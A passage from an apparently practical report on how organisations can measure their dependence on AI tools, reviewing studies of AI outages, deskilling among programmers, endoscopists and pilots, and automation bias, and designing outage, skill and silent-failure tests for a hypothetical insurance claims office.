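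The difference in outcome measures probably explains more. Someone who makes one code change instead of five still counts as active in the 2024 paper, but the 2025 study records a loss of four changes. This may not explain everything, since Kreitmeir and Raschky report that their findings broadly hold when they use counts. The two papers also use different comparison countries, and Bonabi and colleagues matched each Italian programmer to similar ones abroad. Their "novices" are newer to GitHub than the 2024 paper's less experienced group, which includes half of all accounts.

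For programmers as a whole, the two papers' results are closer than they look. The 2024 estimate is consistent with a fall of up to about 4% in the chance of producing something on a given day, and the 2025 estimate is consistent with a fall in output of as little as 2%. The results for beginners do conflict, and nobody has reanalysed both datasets in the same way to find out why.

Both papers describe an early generation of tools. Kreitmeir and Raschky attribute the improvement among beginners to ChatGPT's mistakes, and cite a study in which it answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly. Losing a tool like that could well help somebody who couldn't spot the errors. In 2023 programmers also mostly copied code from a chat window, whereas many now hand whole tasks to AI agents. Neither 6.4% nor zero is a sensible estimate of what a software team would lose today.

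One result from the ban bears on transactive memory and may have held up better. During the ban, Italian programmers reviewed each other's code, reported problems and joined discussions about as often as before (a ratio of 0.972, a difference that could be chance), so they do not seem to have turned to each other to replace ChatGPT. This activity rose only after ChatGPT came back, to 9.6% above its earlier level.

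### Planned withdrawals

People are just as slow to turn to each other when they give up AI voluntarily. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked 11 heavy users of AI in South Korea to do without it for four consecutive working days. Those who found this too hard could install software that blocked AI services. One person didn't follow the rules, which left ten people aged 22 to 36: six university students, a DJ, a content creator, a junior developer and a private English teacher. Several normally used AI more than 20 times a day. Each wrote at least five diary entries a day, 200 in all, and gave an interview afterwards.

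Some participants postponed work. One said she had been putting things off and could start on them now that the study was over. Others accepted lower standards, for example by sending a professor an email in English that they would normally have had ChatGPT correct. They underestimated how long tasks would take, and some worked overtime as a result.

They were also reluctant to ask people for help. Several assumed that others would find their questions tiresome, and one feared being seen as a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who asks what he could easily look up. Two of those who did ask found people more helpful than the AI. This reluctance is a problem for any office that counts on its staff asking one another when the AI fails, because planners may know who understands drainage and still not want to bother her.

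Some of the effects were good. People said that when they had to reason their work through, they understood it better and it felt more like their own.

Ten people are enough to show that a reaction exists and to suggest what a larger test should look for, but not to say how common the reaction is. Even if none of the ten had reacted in some particular way, up to about a quarter of similar people might still do so (with a true share of 26%, the chance of seeing no case in ten is 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%). The study also had no comparison group, and nobody measured how much work the ten produced or how good it was, so we can't use it to estimate a percentage loss.

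Randomised experiments provide a comparison group but are usually less realistic. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), an experiment with fraction problems gave some people an AI for the first 12 problems and then took it away. They solved more problems than the others while they had the AI, but afterwards they solved only 57%, fewer than people who had never had it, and gave up on more. The comparison may be a little unfair, because the researchers excluded anyone who couldn't do basic fractions, and some people in the AI group may have passed that check only because the AI answered for them. The researchers ran a second experiment to address this.

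*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found a different result. After a problem-solving task, everyone answered questions about it without AI. Those who had used AI for the task did no worse than those who hadn't, and less educated people did slightly better. The results probably differ because this experiment asked people about the case they had just worked on with the AI, so they could use what it had told them, while the first experiment gave them new problems, as an outage does. Both experiments cover a single session, so they don't measure whether people lose skills over months.

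### How these tests mislead

Some of the errors make a loss look smaller than it is and others make it look larger, so an assessor can't just add a safety margin to the result.

*Users switch providers.* When only ChatGPT is down, an investor or programmer may open Claude instead. Italians had fewer alternatives during the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought that Claude and Google's Bard were available, but Bonabi and colleagues checked the release dates and found that neither had launched in Europe. Searches for ways around the block jumped in Italy in the first days. An estimate that includes such switching can be used to predict the effect of another outage at one provider, but it understates the effect of losing all of them. LeCompte, in *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*, describes a study by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic that separates outages at one provider from those at several, which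 would show how much switching helps. Overlapping outages like those of September 2026 should make this easier to study.

*Short outages delay work.* On the third day, Wu's operators made up part of the work they had missed. A study that ends when the AI returns counts all postponed work as lost. The same study could underestimate the loss from a withdrawal of several months, because people can postpone difficult work for a day but not for months, and the difficult work may be what they can't do without the AI.

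*Not everyone observed uses the AI.* Bonabi and colleagues measured all Italian programmers on GitHub who were active in the period, whether or not they had ever opened ChatGPT. If the ban affected only users, then

average loss = share who use the AI × loss among users.

If a quarter of the people in the study used ChatGPT, an average loss of 6.4% would mean a loss of about 26% among users. If half did, it would be about 13%. The study doesn't give the actual share, so we can't apply the 6.4% to an office where everybody uses AI all day.

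*Volunteers know that the AI will return.* People in the Korean study could wait for it to return on the fifth day or leave at any time, and one said she wouldn't have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week. Tests that rely on volunteers are likely to miss the people who would lose most without AI. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, ran into this problem in a large study of how much AI speeds up software developers, which had them do some tasks without it. So many developers refused to work without AI that METR called its results an unreliable signal that probably understated the speed-up. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have driven others away.

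### A test for the claims office

The claims office can avoid most of these problems because it can include everyone and choose what to record. Suppose it settles 250 claims a week with the AI, and the same number of staff settled 200 a week before the AI.

The test should cover every claim that arrives, including the difficult ones, from the first email to the payment. Staff type in the claims, price the repairs and write the letters themselves, and the office blocks both the AI tools it pays for and the chatbots on people's own accounts. Nobody in the office can do the fraud checks, so these need a safeguard. The supplier could keep the fraud scores running but show them only to one manager outside the test. She stops any payment that looks seriously wrong, and afterwards the office can count the suspicious claims that staff let through.

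The test should take the AI away from everyone at the same time. Testing half the office would be less disruptive, but it would hide the worst bottleneck. Assessing claims takes 30% of the staff's time, or six full-time jobs, and only four people can still do it by hand. If half the claims were processed without AI, assessing them would take at least three people, and the four could cope. Assessing all the claims would take at least six, so the office could handle no more than two thirds of its usual number, even if the assessors worked as fast by hand as with the AI. In a test of half the office, people could also ask colleagues who still had the AI.

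Staff should take part in the tests as a normal part of their job. If the office excuses anyone for a good reason, it should record who they are and which tasks they do. Staff should know that a test will take place in the next three months and last three to ten working days, but not the exact dates. Otherwise they could finish all the difficult work the day before or put it off until the test ends. The office should choose the week at random, because a manager would be tempted to pick a quiet one.

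Five working days is a reasonable length for a first test, long enough for Wu's second-day dip to appear and for people to run out of work they can put off. A one-day test would also be too imprecise. If the office settles 30 claims on a day when it would normally settle 50, the ratio is 0.6, but chance alone gives a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 0.9. With 150 claims in a week against the usual 250, the interval narrows to about 0.5 to 0.7. (The approximate formula takes the logarithm of the ratio and adds or subtracts 1.96 × √(1/150 + 1/250).) Real weeks vary by more than chance alone, so the office should also compare the test week with several earlier weeks and, if it has one, with a sister office that kept its AI.

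A one-week test still can't show how the office would manage in its second month without AI, when staff might have found a better way to share the work or might be worn out by overtime. To learn more, the office could run one step, such as assessment, without AI for a month. It could also check whether the fifth day of the one-week test went better than the first.

The office should record:

1. claims settled each day, and how long customers waited
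2. errors, found by someone who rechecks a sample of payments without knowing which week they come from
3. overtime, and any tasks that staff postponed or dropped
4. whom people asked for help, and whom they decided not to ask
5. the same figures for three weeks after the AI returns.

With these figures the office can calculate both kinds of loss. In the test week it settled 150 claims, 100 fewer than it normally does with the AI. Fifty of those were lost gain, and the other 50 were a fall below the baseline. If staff then settle 280 a week for the next three weeks, they will clear 90 of the 100 missing claims, so most of the harm was delay. If they do that by working every Saturday, the overtime is also part of the loss.

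Before the test starts, the office needs a rule for stopping it, based on the limits it has already set for its services. It might decide that nobody with a flooded home should wait more than one working day for a first payment, and that the backlog must not pass 150 claims. If an urgent claim is about to miss its deadline, a manager can process it with the AI, and the office counts it as a claim that staff couldn't handle in time. If that happens more than five times, or the backlog reaches the limit, the manager ends the test. Nobody should end it early just because the results look clear, since that tends to exaggerate whatever the first days happened to show. If the manager has to stop the test on the third day, the office has learned that it can't stay within its limits for a week without the AI.

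## Check whether unaided skill is eroding

In its test week the claims office settled 150 claims, down from 200 a week before the AI. Staff may have forgotten how to do some of the work, but one week can't show that, because only four people can still assess claims by hand and everyone was doing unfamiliar jobs in a hurry. To find out whether skill is fading, the office has to test the same people on the same task more than once and compare the results with what they could do before the AI.

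Suppose that before the AI, 80 out of every 100 repair estimates by the four assessors came within a tenth of the final bill, and that with the AI 90 do. After a year the office tests the assessors without the AI, and they manage 79. Ten of the 11 points they lose are the gain from the AI, so their own skill is more or less intact. A year later they manage 70 without it, which is ten points below the baseline instead of one. If the office had run only the later test, it could still have separated the lost gain from the fall below baseline, but it wouldn't know whether the assessors had been getting worse for two years or were just rusty that week. Without the baseline, the two tests would have shown the decline between them but not how much skill the assessors had lost before the first test.

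People can lack a skill because they lost it through disuse (*deskilling*) or because the AI did the work from the start and they never acquired it (*never-skilling*). *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* traces both terms to Berzin and Topol, who added a third, *mis-skilling*, for people who pick up bad habits by accepting an AI's mistakes.

### Colonoscopies without the AI

The best field evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, because doctors repeat the same examination many times and clinics count the results. The doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor withdraws the camera. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

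Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the centres introduced AI in late 2021, doctors had it for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) explains that the researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

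One objection critics raise is that the earlier and later patients differed. But 62% of the earlier patients were women, against 55% of the later ones, and doctors find adenomas more often in men, so the difference in sex should have raised the later detection rate. Unrecorded differences could still matter, and Zhou notes that it isn't clear whether the later patients who went without AI were chosen at random.

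Budzyń and colleagues also didn't report withdrawal times, or how long each doctor spent looking. If doctors hurried on the days without AI, they would have found fewer adenomas even with their skill intact. The missed adenomas would matter just as much to patients, but the problem would be much easier to fix. The researchers' explanation is closer to this than to lost skill. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) quotes their view that clinicians may become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without AI.

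The secondary outcomes are weaker evidence against a real loss of skill than they seem. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find them hard to reconcile with such a loss because none fell significantly. But adenomas per examination fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, which is the same proportion as in the main result and narrowly missed statistical significance. Advanced adenomas stayed level (0.062 and 0.063 per examination), but there were only about 50 before and 40 after, too few to show a moderate change.

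Healthcare in Europe's *Using AI support makes endoscopists lose skills, study finds* reports that doctors using the AI found adenomas in 186 of 734 examinations, or 25.3%, compared with 28.4% when they worked unaided before it was introduced. The patients examined with AI that winter may have had fewer adenomas, or the difference could be chance.

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura and colleagues found no decline in doctors' unaided detection over three years at a Japanese centre. The centre put AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers matched 2,356 patients from the AI rooms with 2,356 from the others and tracked the doctors' results with a cumulative sum, a running total of how far results are above or below a target. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates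 improved over time, and the rest stayed level. But doctors can improve over three years for many reasons, and that improvement could hide a loss of skill from using AI.

The choice of measure also matters, because an overall detection rate can hold steady while doctors get worse at finding the most serious growths. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the same journal, Oxford researchers noted that in the Japanese data, doctors found more large adenomas in the rooms without AI, and invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. They suspect that the AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths.

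A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to repeated testing against a baseline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in a fixed order: first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

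| | Before the AI | With the AI | After the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the AI. They seemed to keep about half of the gain afterwards, but this disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors. The three with the lowest starting rates did only 56 of the group's 476 examinations in the last phase, compared with 299 of 678 in the first, which raised the group's average. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its starting rate. Individual doctors' rates moved in both directions. One experienced doctor's rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5% and another's nearly doubled, though both changes were based on small numbers.

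For the experienced doctors, the interval runs from a lasting fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so the trial can't rule out a fall nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also had little reason to rely on the AI, because it didn't help them. The inexperienced doctors were more than a year further into their careers by the last phase and would probably have improved anyway, so "no change" might mean they missed some learning.

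Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The researchers suggest that the effect may wear off once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish figure is the better guide to an outage, because people are still using the AI when it fails, and the Norwegian figure is more useful for a withdrawal of several months.

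### Experiments that take the AI away

None of these studies randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI. Liu and colleagues did this with members of the public in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In their second experiment on fractions, everyone began with three easy problems unaided, so nobody could use the AI to pass the entry check. The comparison group had a sidebar of worked examples that disappeared when the AI did, so both groups had to adjust to a change on the screen. A third experiment used reading comprehension. Each experiment ended with three unaided problems, which people could skip.

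| | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The fairer comparison cut the gap in fractions from 17 points to six, and the difference in skipping could then have been due to chance. So there is good evidence that people solve fewer problems after losing the AI, but weaker evidence that they give up more. Nobody's pay depended on the answers, and an assessor with a customer waiting has more reason to persist.

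How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. Those who ignored it solved 89%. Ignoring a chatbot can't make people better at fractions than those who never had one, so this last group must have been more able or more determined to begin with, although the short pretest found no significant difference. The people who asked for hints may also have been different from the start.

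Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave 124 people puzzles that involved using clues to put six objects in order. People worked for about eight minutes without help, then for 20 minutes in which some could press a button to reveal one object's position, then for another eight minutes without help. People lost points for each press, few in one group and many in another. The researchers measured speed as correctly placed objects per minute.

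Between the first and last phases, the group without AI gained 1.95 objects a minute, the group with expensive help 1.66 and the group with cheap help 1.32. The difference between the no-AI and cheap-help groups is significant only by a lenient test (one-sided, at the 10% level). Because every group got faster, a check against the pre-AI baseline would have shown no problem. For people who are still learning, the right comparison is the progress they would have made without the AI.

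People's performance with the AI was also misleading about their performance without it. When Wu and colleagues predicted people's final speed from their speed in the middle phase, they overestimated those who had asked for help by 0.22 objects a minute and underestimated the others by 0.15. These errors are small relative to the two groups' averages of 3.4 and 3.9, but a manager who judges unaided skill from assisted output would err in the same direction. The number of times people asked for help mattered less than how long they worked on a puzzle before asking.

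### People who never learned

Eight people in the claims office would ask Daniel about an assessment, but he joined after the office started using the AI and has never priced a repair. The four experienced assessors might need a refresher, but he would need training from the beginning. If a refresher takes three weeks and training takes a year, then in a six-month withdrawal of the AI the four would regain their skills within a month, while Daniel would still be in training when it ended.

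Never-skilling can affect experienced staff as well as trainees. *AI In Dental Education*, which summarises a Perspective in *Nature Medicine*, associates never-skilling with early training and deskilling with experienced staff, but *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that an experienced clinician may know little about one particular kind of case. In the claims office, someone with 20 years' experience may never have assessed damage to solar panels if the first such claims came in after the AI was introduced.

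Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this kind of learning with 52 software developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half could consult an AI that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, and didn't finish the tasks significantly sooner. Developers with AI scored lower on average at every level of experience, including those with seven years or more.

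The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think that developers without AI learned to find errors because they ran into more of them and had to fix them. This is a concern for anyone who plans to rely on staff to check an AI's work, since staff who have only approved its output may never learn what its mistakes look like.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the developers' screens and sorted their use of AI into six patterns. Average scores for understanding the library were between 24% and 39% in three of the patterns, and between 65% and 86% in the other three. The four developers who had the AI write everything took 19.5 minutes and scored 39%, while the seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. But the groups are tiny, and because people chose their own way of working, the results may partly reflect differences between the developers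 themselves.

There is little evidence over longer periods. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examines the practice records of competitive programmers, who also take part in contests where they can't use AI. Newer cohorts practise in a way that looks like work with AI, and established programmers taking up AI do not account for the change. The paper states that this doesn't prove AI caused it. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that, among six endoscopists, those who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies, which is the opposite of never-skilling.

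Tests of individuals can miss never-skilling. If two of the four assessors retire and the other two score as well as ever, the test results will look healthy even though the office has lost half of its ability to assess claims by hand. The office should therefore also count each year how many people have ever done the task unaided. New recruits have no pre-AI baseline, so the office should compare their unaided skill with that of earlier recruits after the same time in the job.

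### What pilots forget

Airlines have used automation for much longer, and their experience suggests which skills erode first. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues had experienced pilots fly a simulator with less and less automation. According to Inside Science, the pilots flew first without the autopilot, then also without the flight director (the display that shows the pilot where to steer), and finally with no automation at all.

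The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that they had more trouble keeping track of where they were without a map display, and Margondai and colleagues add that they also had more trouble diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Casner called building a mental picture of the flight "flat-out intellectual work". Research from the 1970s had already found that pilots who stopped flying kept well-learned hand skills but lost much of their memory for procedures and calculations within a few months.

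How well pilots keep these skills may depend on how actively they follow the flight while the automation is flying. This fits the puzzle experiment, in which people who thought longer before asking for help gained more. Claims staff should therefore keep their typing and the routine of filling in an estimate. They will probably get worse at judgements such as deciding which clause of a policy applies or noticing that a crack is older than the storm, especially if they approve the AI's figure without working through the claim.

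It is less clear how fast these skills come back. Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026), a group that includes flight-safety staff at Lufthansa, describe the decay in *Flight rules for clinical AI* as predictable and reversible, as long as someone deals with it. Aviation does this with regular simulator time (48 hours every three years under European rules). But a pilot who rehearses regularly never loses as much skill as someone who has stopped altogether. Lenharo reports a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system that did not involve AI for more than a decade. When their firm took it away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

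### When the loss is small or doesn't matter

People have handed work to tools for centuries, often with no obvious harm. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which pupils who used calculators got better at arithmetic and problem-solving. They also cite a review of 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults, in which those who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment, though this may be because people whose minds are failing give up their devices. Generative AI could be different because it takes over composing arguments as well as storing information and calculating, but Margondai and colleagues call this a hypothesis.

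AI can also teach, as it did the support agents who kept much of their speed during outages. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people in supervised tests. Access to an AI assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 61st, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked for explanations gained most, while those who had asked the assistant to write text lost their gains once they no longer had access.

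The experiments that found harm were short. Liu and colleagues' sessions took about 15 minutes and tested people immediately afterwards, so they can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day. Over months the effect might grow, or people might learn to use the AI in ways that avoid it. The six-point drop therefore can't be multiplied up to estimate the loss over a year of work.

Losing some skills matters little. Nobody in the claims office needs to be able to write a letter from a blank page, because the office could use its old templates if the AI failed. The office should check only the skills that its fallbacks depend on.

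### How to run the check

The map already shows where staff are the fallback and who has to check the AI's work, so it shows which skills to test. In the claims office, these are assessment skills, particularly the judgements most likely to fade. Closed claims from before the AI make good test material because the final repair bill is on file. Each assessor should get claims that a colleague handled, together with the price list of the time. The baseline is how often the assessors' own estimates from those years came within a tenth of the bill. An office without such records can use its first test as the baseline, but can then measure only later changes.

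The office should record time as well as accuracy. In the puzzle experiment, people with easy access to AI help ended up as accurate as everyone else but took about 112 seconds a puzzle, against 92 for people without AI. The office also has to make sure that people don't use AI during the test. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI did so, and in the next, after explicit warnings, about 25% did. The researchers solved this by recording screens. Regular testing of unaided skill is unusual. Ong and colleagues name Britain's screening programme for diabetic eye disease as one of the few that routinely measure their human graders' performance.

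Before the first test, managers should decide how large a drop matters, based on the harm to customers. A ten-point fall in the claims office means that ten more customers in every 100 get a payment that is off by more than a tenth. The Polish fall was only six points, but it meant that doctors found no adenoma in about six more patients in every 100. Statistical significance doesn't show whether a drop is serious, because a trivial drop will be significant with enough cases and a serious one won't be with too few.

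The number of cases needed for each test is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²,

where *p* is the baseline rate and *q* the lower rate the office wants to be able to detect. With that many cases in the baseline and in the later test, the office has an 80% chance of detecting such a fall at the usual 5% threshold. From a baseline of 80% it would need:

| Fall to | Cases in each test |
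|---|---|
| 60% | About 80 |
| 70% | About 290 |
| 75% | About 1,090 |

Halving the drop that the office wants to detect roughly quadruples the sample it needs. Even a trial of 5,013 examinations was planned with too small a sample. Pedersen and colleagues planned 688 examinations per phase for each experience group, to detect a change from 30% to 35%. The formula gives about 1,375, so their plan had an 80% chance of detecting that change only with the two groups combined. With the numbers they reached, they had about a 70% chance of detecting a lasting five-point fall among the experienced doctors, and less than a 50% chance among the inexperienced.

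The claims office could ask each of its four assessors to do 20 old claims unaided every quarter. The 80 claims from each quarter would be enough to detect a collapse to 60%, and the 320 from a full year would be enough to detect a fall to 70%. Each assessor would do only 80 claims a year, so the office could detect only a very large drop in any one person's skill. It would learn more from the same claims by recording how far off each estimate was, instead of only whether it was close enough. Quarterly testing makes sense because the Polish fall appeared within three months. The tests also give assessors practice, so if the office tests only some of its staff, the others may be losing skill faster than the results suggest.

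Frequent tests also produce false alarms. If each test has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant fall when nothing has changed, 12 tests over three years have about a one in four chance of producing at least one false alarm. So before acting on a bad result, the office should have the assessors work without the AI for a fortnight and then repeat the test. If their scores recover, the problem was probably attention or rustiness, and the office can expect them to start any outage badly but improve quickly. If their scores don't recover, the assessors have probably lost some of the skill, and the office should stop counting on their old speed and accuracy when it plans for a long withdrawal of the AI.

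## Test for AI that still answers but cannot be trusted

Suppose the supplier of the claims software updates the payment tool, and the tool starts pricing some repairs from an old list. It still proposes a payment within seconds, with the usual breakdown, and nobody tells staff to switch to the fallback. The quarterly tests of unaided skill won't reveal the fault either, because assessors take them without the tool.

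In a silent failure, unlike an outage, work still gets done, but badly. The office sends out wrong payments until someone notices. It then has to recheck what it sent and do without the tool, even though the tool still runs.

In transactive terms, the first stage is misplaced credibility, in which staff still trust the AI's knowledge as they did when it deserved trust. In the second stage that credibility collapses, and the office loses the AI's share of its knowledge much as it would in a forced withdrawal. It may lose more, because some of the staff's trust in one another also depended on the AI. Daniel's reputation in the claims office rests on payments that the AI proposed, so his colleagues could lose confidence in him and the tool at the same time.

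### What a silent failure costs

The number of wrong payments that reach customers is

claims per day × error rate × (1 − share caught) × days unnoticed.

In an example with invented numbers, the office settles 50 claims a day, and the fault makes 8 in every 100 otherwise correct payments wrong. The share of these errors caught depends on how many payments people can check without the AI, and only the four assessors can judge a repair estimate. If each spends a quarter of a 35-hour week checking, at half an hour a payment, together they check 70 of the week's 250 payments, or 28%. If they spot nine in ten of the errors in those, the office catches about 25% of all errors.

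| | Noticed after 60 working days | Noticed after 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims settled during the fault | 3,000 | 500 |
| Wrong payments sent because of it | 180 | 30 |
| Payments still to recheck | 2,160 | 360 |
| Hours of rechecking | 1,080 | 180 |
| Weeks for four assessors doing nothing else | 7.7 | 1.3 |

The office has to recheck far more than the 180 mistaken payments because nobody knows which ones they are. It could shorten the rechecking by finding out when the fault began and which repairs it affected. Meanwhile, the same four people are also the only fallback for new claims.

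Noticing the fault sooner helps more than doing more checks. If the assessors doubled their checking, the office would still send about 120 wrong payments in 60 days. The checks they already do could reveal the fault within a fortnight if someone added up the corrections. When the tool is sound, about 10 payments in 100 are off by more than a tenth, so the assessors normally find about six a week. With the fault, they find 11. Split between four people, the increase is only one or two each, which anyone might put down to a bad week. Together, they would find about 23 in a fortnight instead of the expected 13, and chance would produce a total that high only about once in 200 fortnights.

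### How readily people accept wrong answers

The experiments closest to a silent failure let people learn to trust a system before it goes wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

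Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied the AI's track record in the third experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In it, 420 psychology students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, and then received advice on five of them. About half discussed each of the five with GPT-4.5, which the researchers told to argue for a particular answer. For the first four questions, its answers were either all right or all wrong. The fifth was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the AI always argued for a wrong answer. The table shows the share of students who switched to that answer.

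| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, students could not tell a good adviser from a bad one (the gap between 38% and 48% could be chance). With feedback, they learned to distrust the bad one, but two thirds (67%) followed the good one when it made its first mistake. An office whose AI has worked well for two years is probably most like the group that had feedback and a good adviser. The 67% is a rough figure, because the researchers had not planned to compare the two groups whose adviser had been right, and each had only about 50 people. Students who saw only a one-line hint naming an answer switched much less often (17% overall, against 42% after a conversation). A tool that gives arguments for its answers may therefore do more damage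 when it fails than one that only gives a figure.

Training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 84.9%, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. If the gap came entirely from the three flawed cases, it was about 28 points on those. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was presumably larger.

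A high acceptance rate can overstate how much a faulty AI misleads people. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Two thirds of the people could consult a chatbot that gave either the right answer or the tempting one. When people consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. But many would have chosen the tempting answer anyway, since people without the chatbot got only 45.8% right. People with a faulty chatbot available got 31.5% right, so on balance it misled about three in ten of those who would otherwise have been right. People consulted it about half the time, so its influence on those who did lies somewhere between 31% and 80%.

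A wrong answer can also stop people from asking for help. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked about tiny details in films, chosen so that the AI was nearly always wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people with access to it only 6%. In the second experiment, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. Paying people for right answers and fining them for wrong ones helped only a little (17% correct with AI, 33% without). In the claims office, an assessor who doesn't know a figure asks a colleague, but a plausible figure from the AI removes her reason to ask.

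The researchers in all these studies planted errors far more often than a decent tool would make them. Evidence from a setting closer to real use is more encouraging. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of responses from an AI called AMIE. Cardiologists overseeing AMIE usually spotted the fabrications, and they made fewer errors overall with it than without it. However, those cardiologists could judge the answers for themselves, and most of the claims staff cannot.

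### Who can still check

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify independently. If so, the claims office is most likely to accept errors where it has the fewest people to find them. Asking the AI to explain itself does not reliably prevent this. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors who received a misleading response often kept their wrong answer or did worse, and showing them the model's reasoning didn't help.

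People may also become less able to check AI output as they use AI more. Akgun and Toker cite a survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues, in which those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its output, while those with more confidence in their own ability to evaluate it reported thinking more critically. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, tried to track this with three surveys over six months at a German institute of technology. Daily use of AI rose from 52% of respondents to 96%. The share who said they could check the correctness of answers to difficult problems rose from 85.7% to 91.4%, then fell to 68.1%. In the last survey, 93.8% thought their answer to the hardest of four maths problems was correct, but only 47.8% of the answers were.

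This is weak evidence for a decline. The surveys had 21, 36 and 23 respondents, a convenience sample of students and staff who were not all the same people each time. The share of students rose from 43% to 61%. The fall from 85.7% to 68.1% is about 18 people in 21 against 15 in 22, which could easily be chance, and the researchers ran no statistical tests. They had no comparison group and measured how confident people were in checking, not how well they checked, so some respondents may have become more realistic. The figures of 93.8% and 47.8% aren't comparable either, because only people who had used ChatGPT on the problem rated its answer. An office that wants to know its own capacity would learn more from counting the people who can judge a repair estimate and the hours they can spare.

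### When everyone makes the same mistake

Twenty assessors working by hand make different mistakes, and a colleague's second look often catches them. If they all rely on one model, they make the same mistakes, and a second opinion from a colleague who uses that model adds nothing. This is *common-mode error*, the silent version of a common-mode failure. It can also affect several companies at once. If five insurers used the same tool and it underpriced ceilings, each would find its payments in line with the market and could miss the error.

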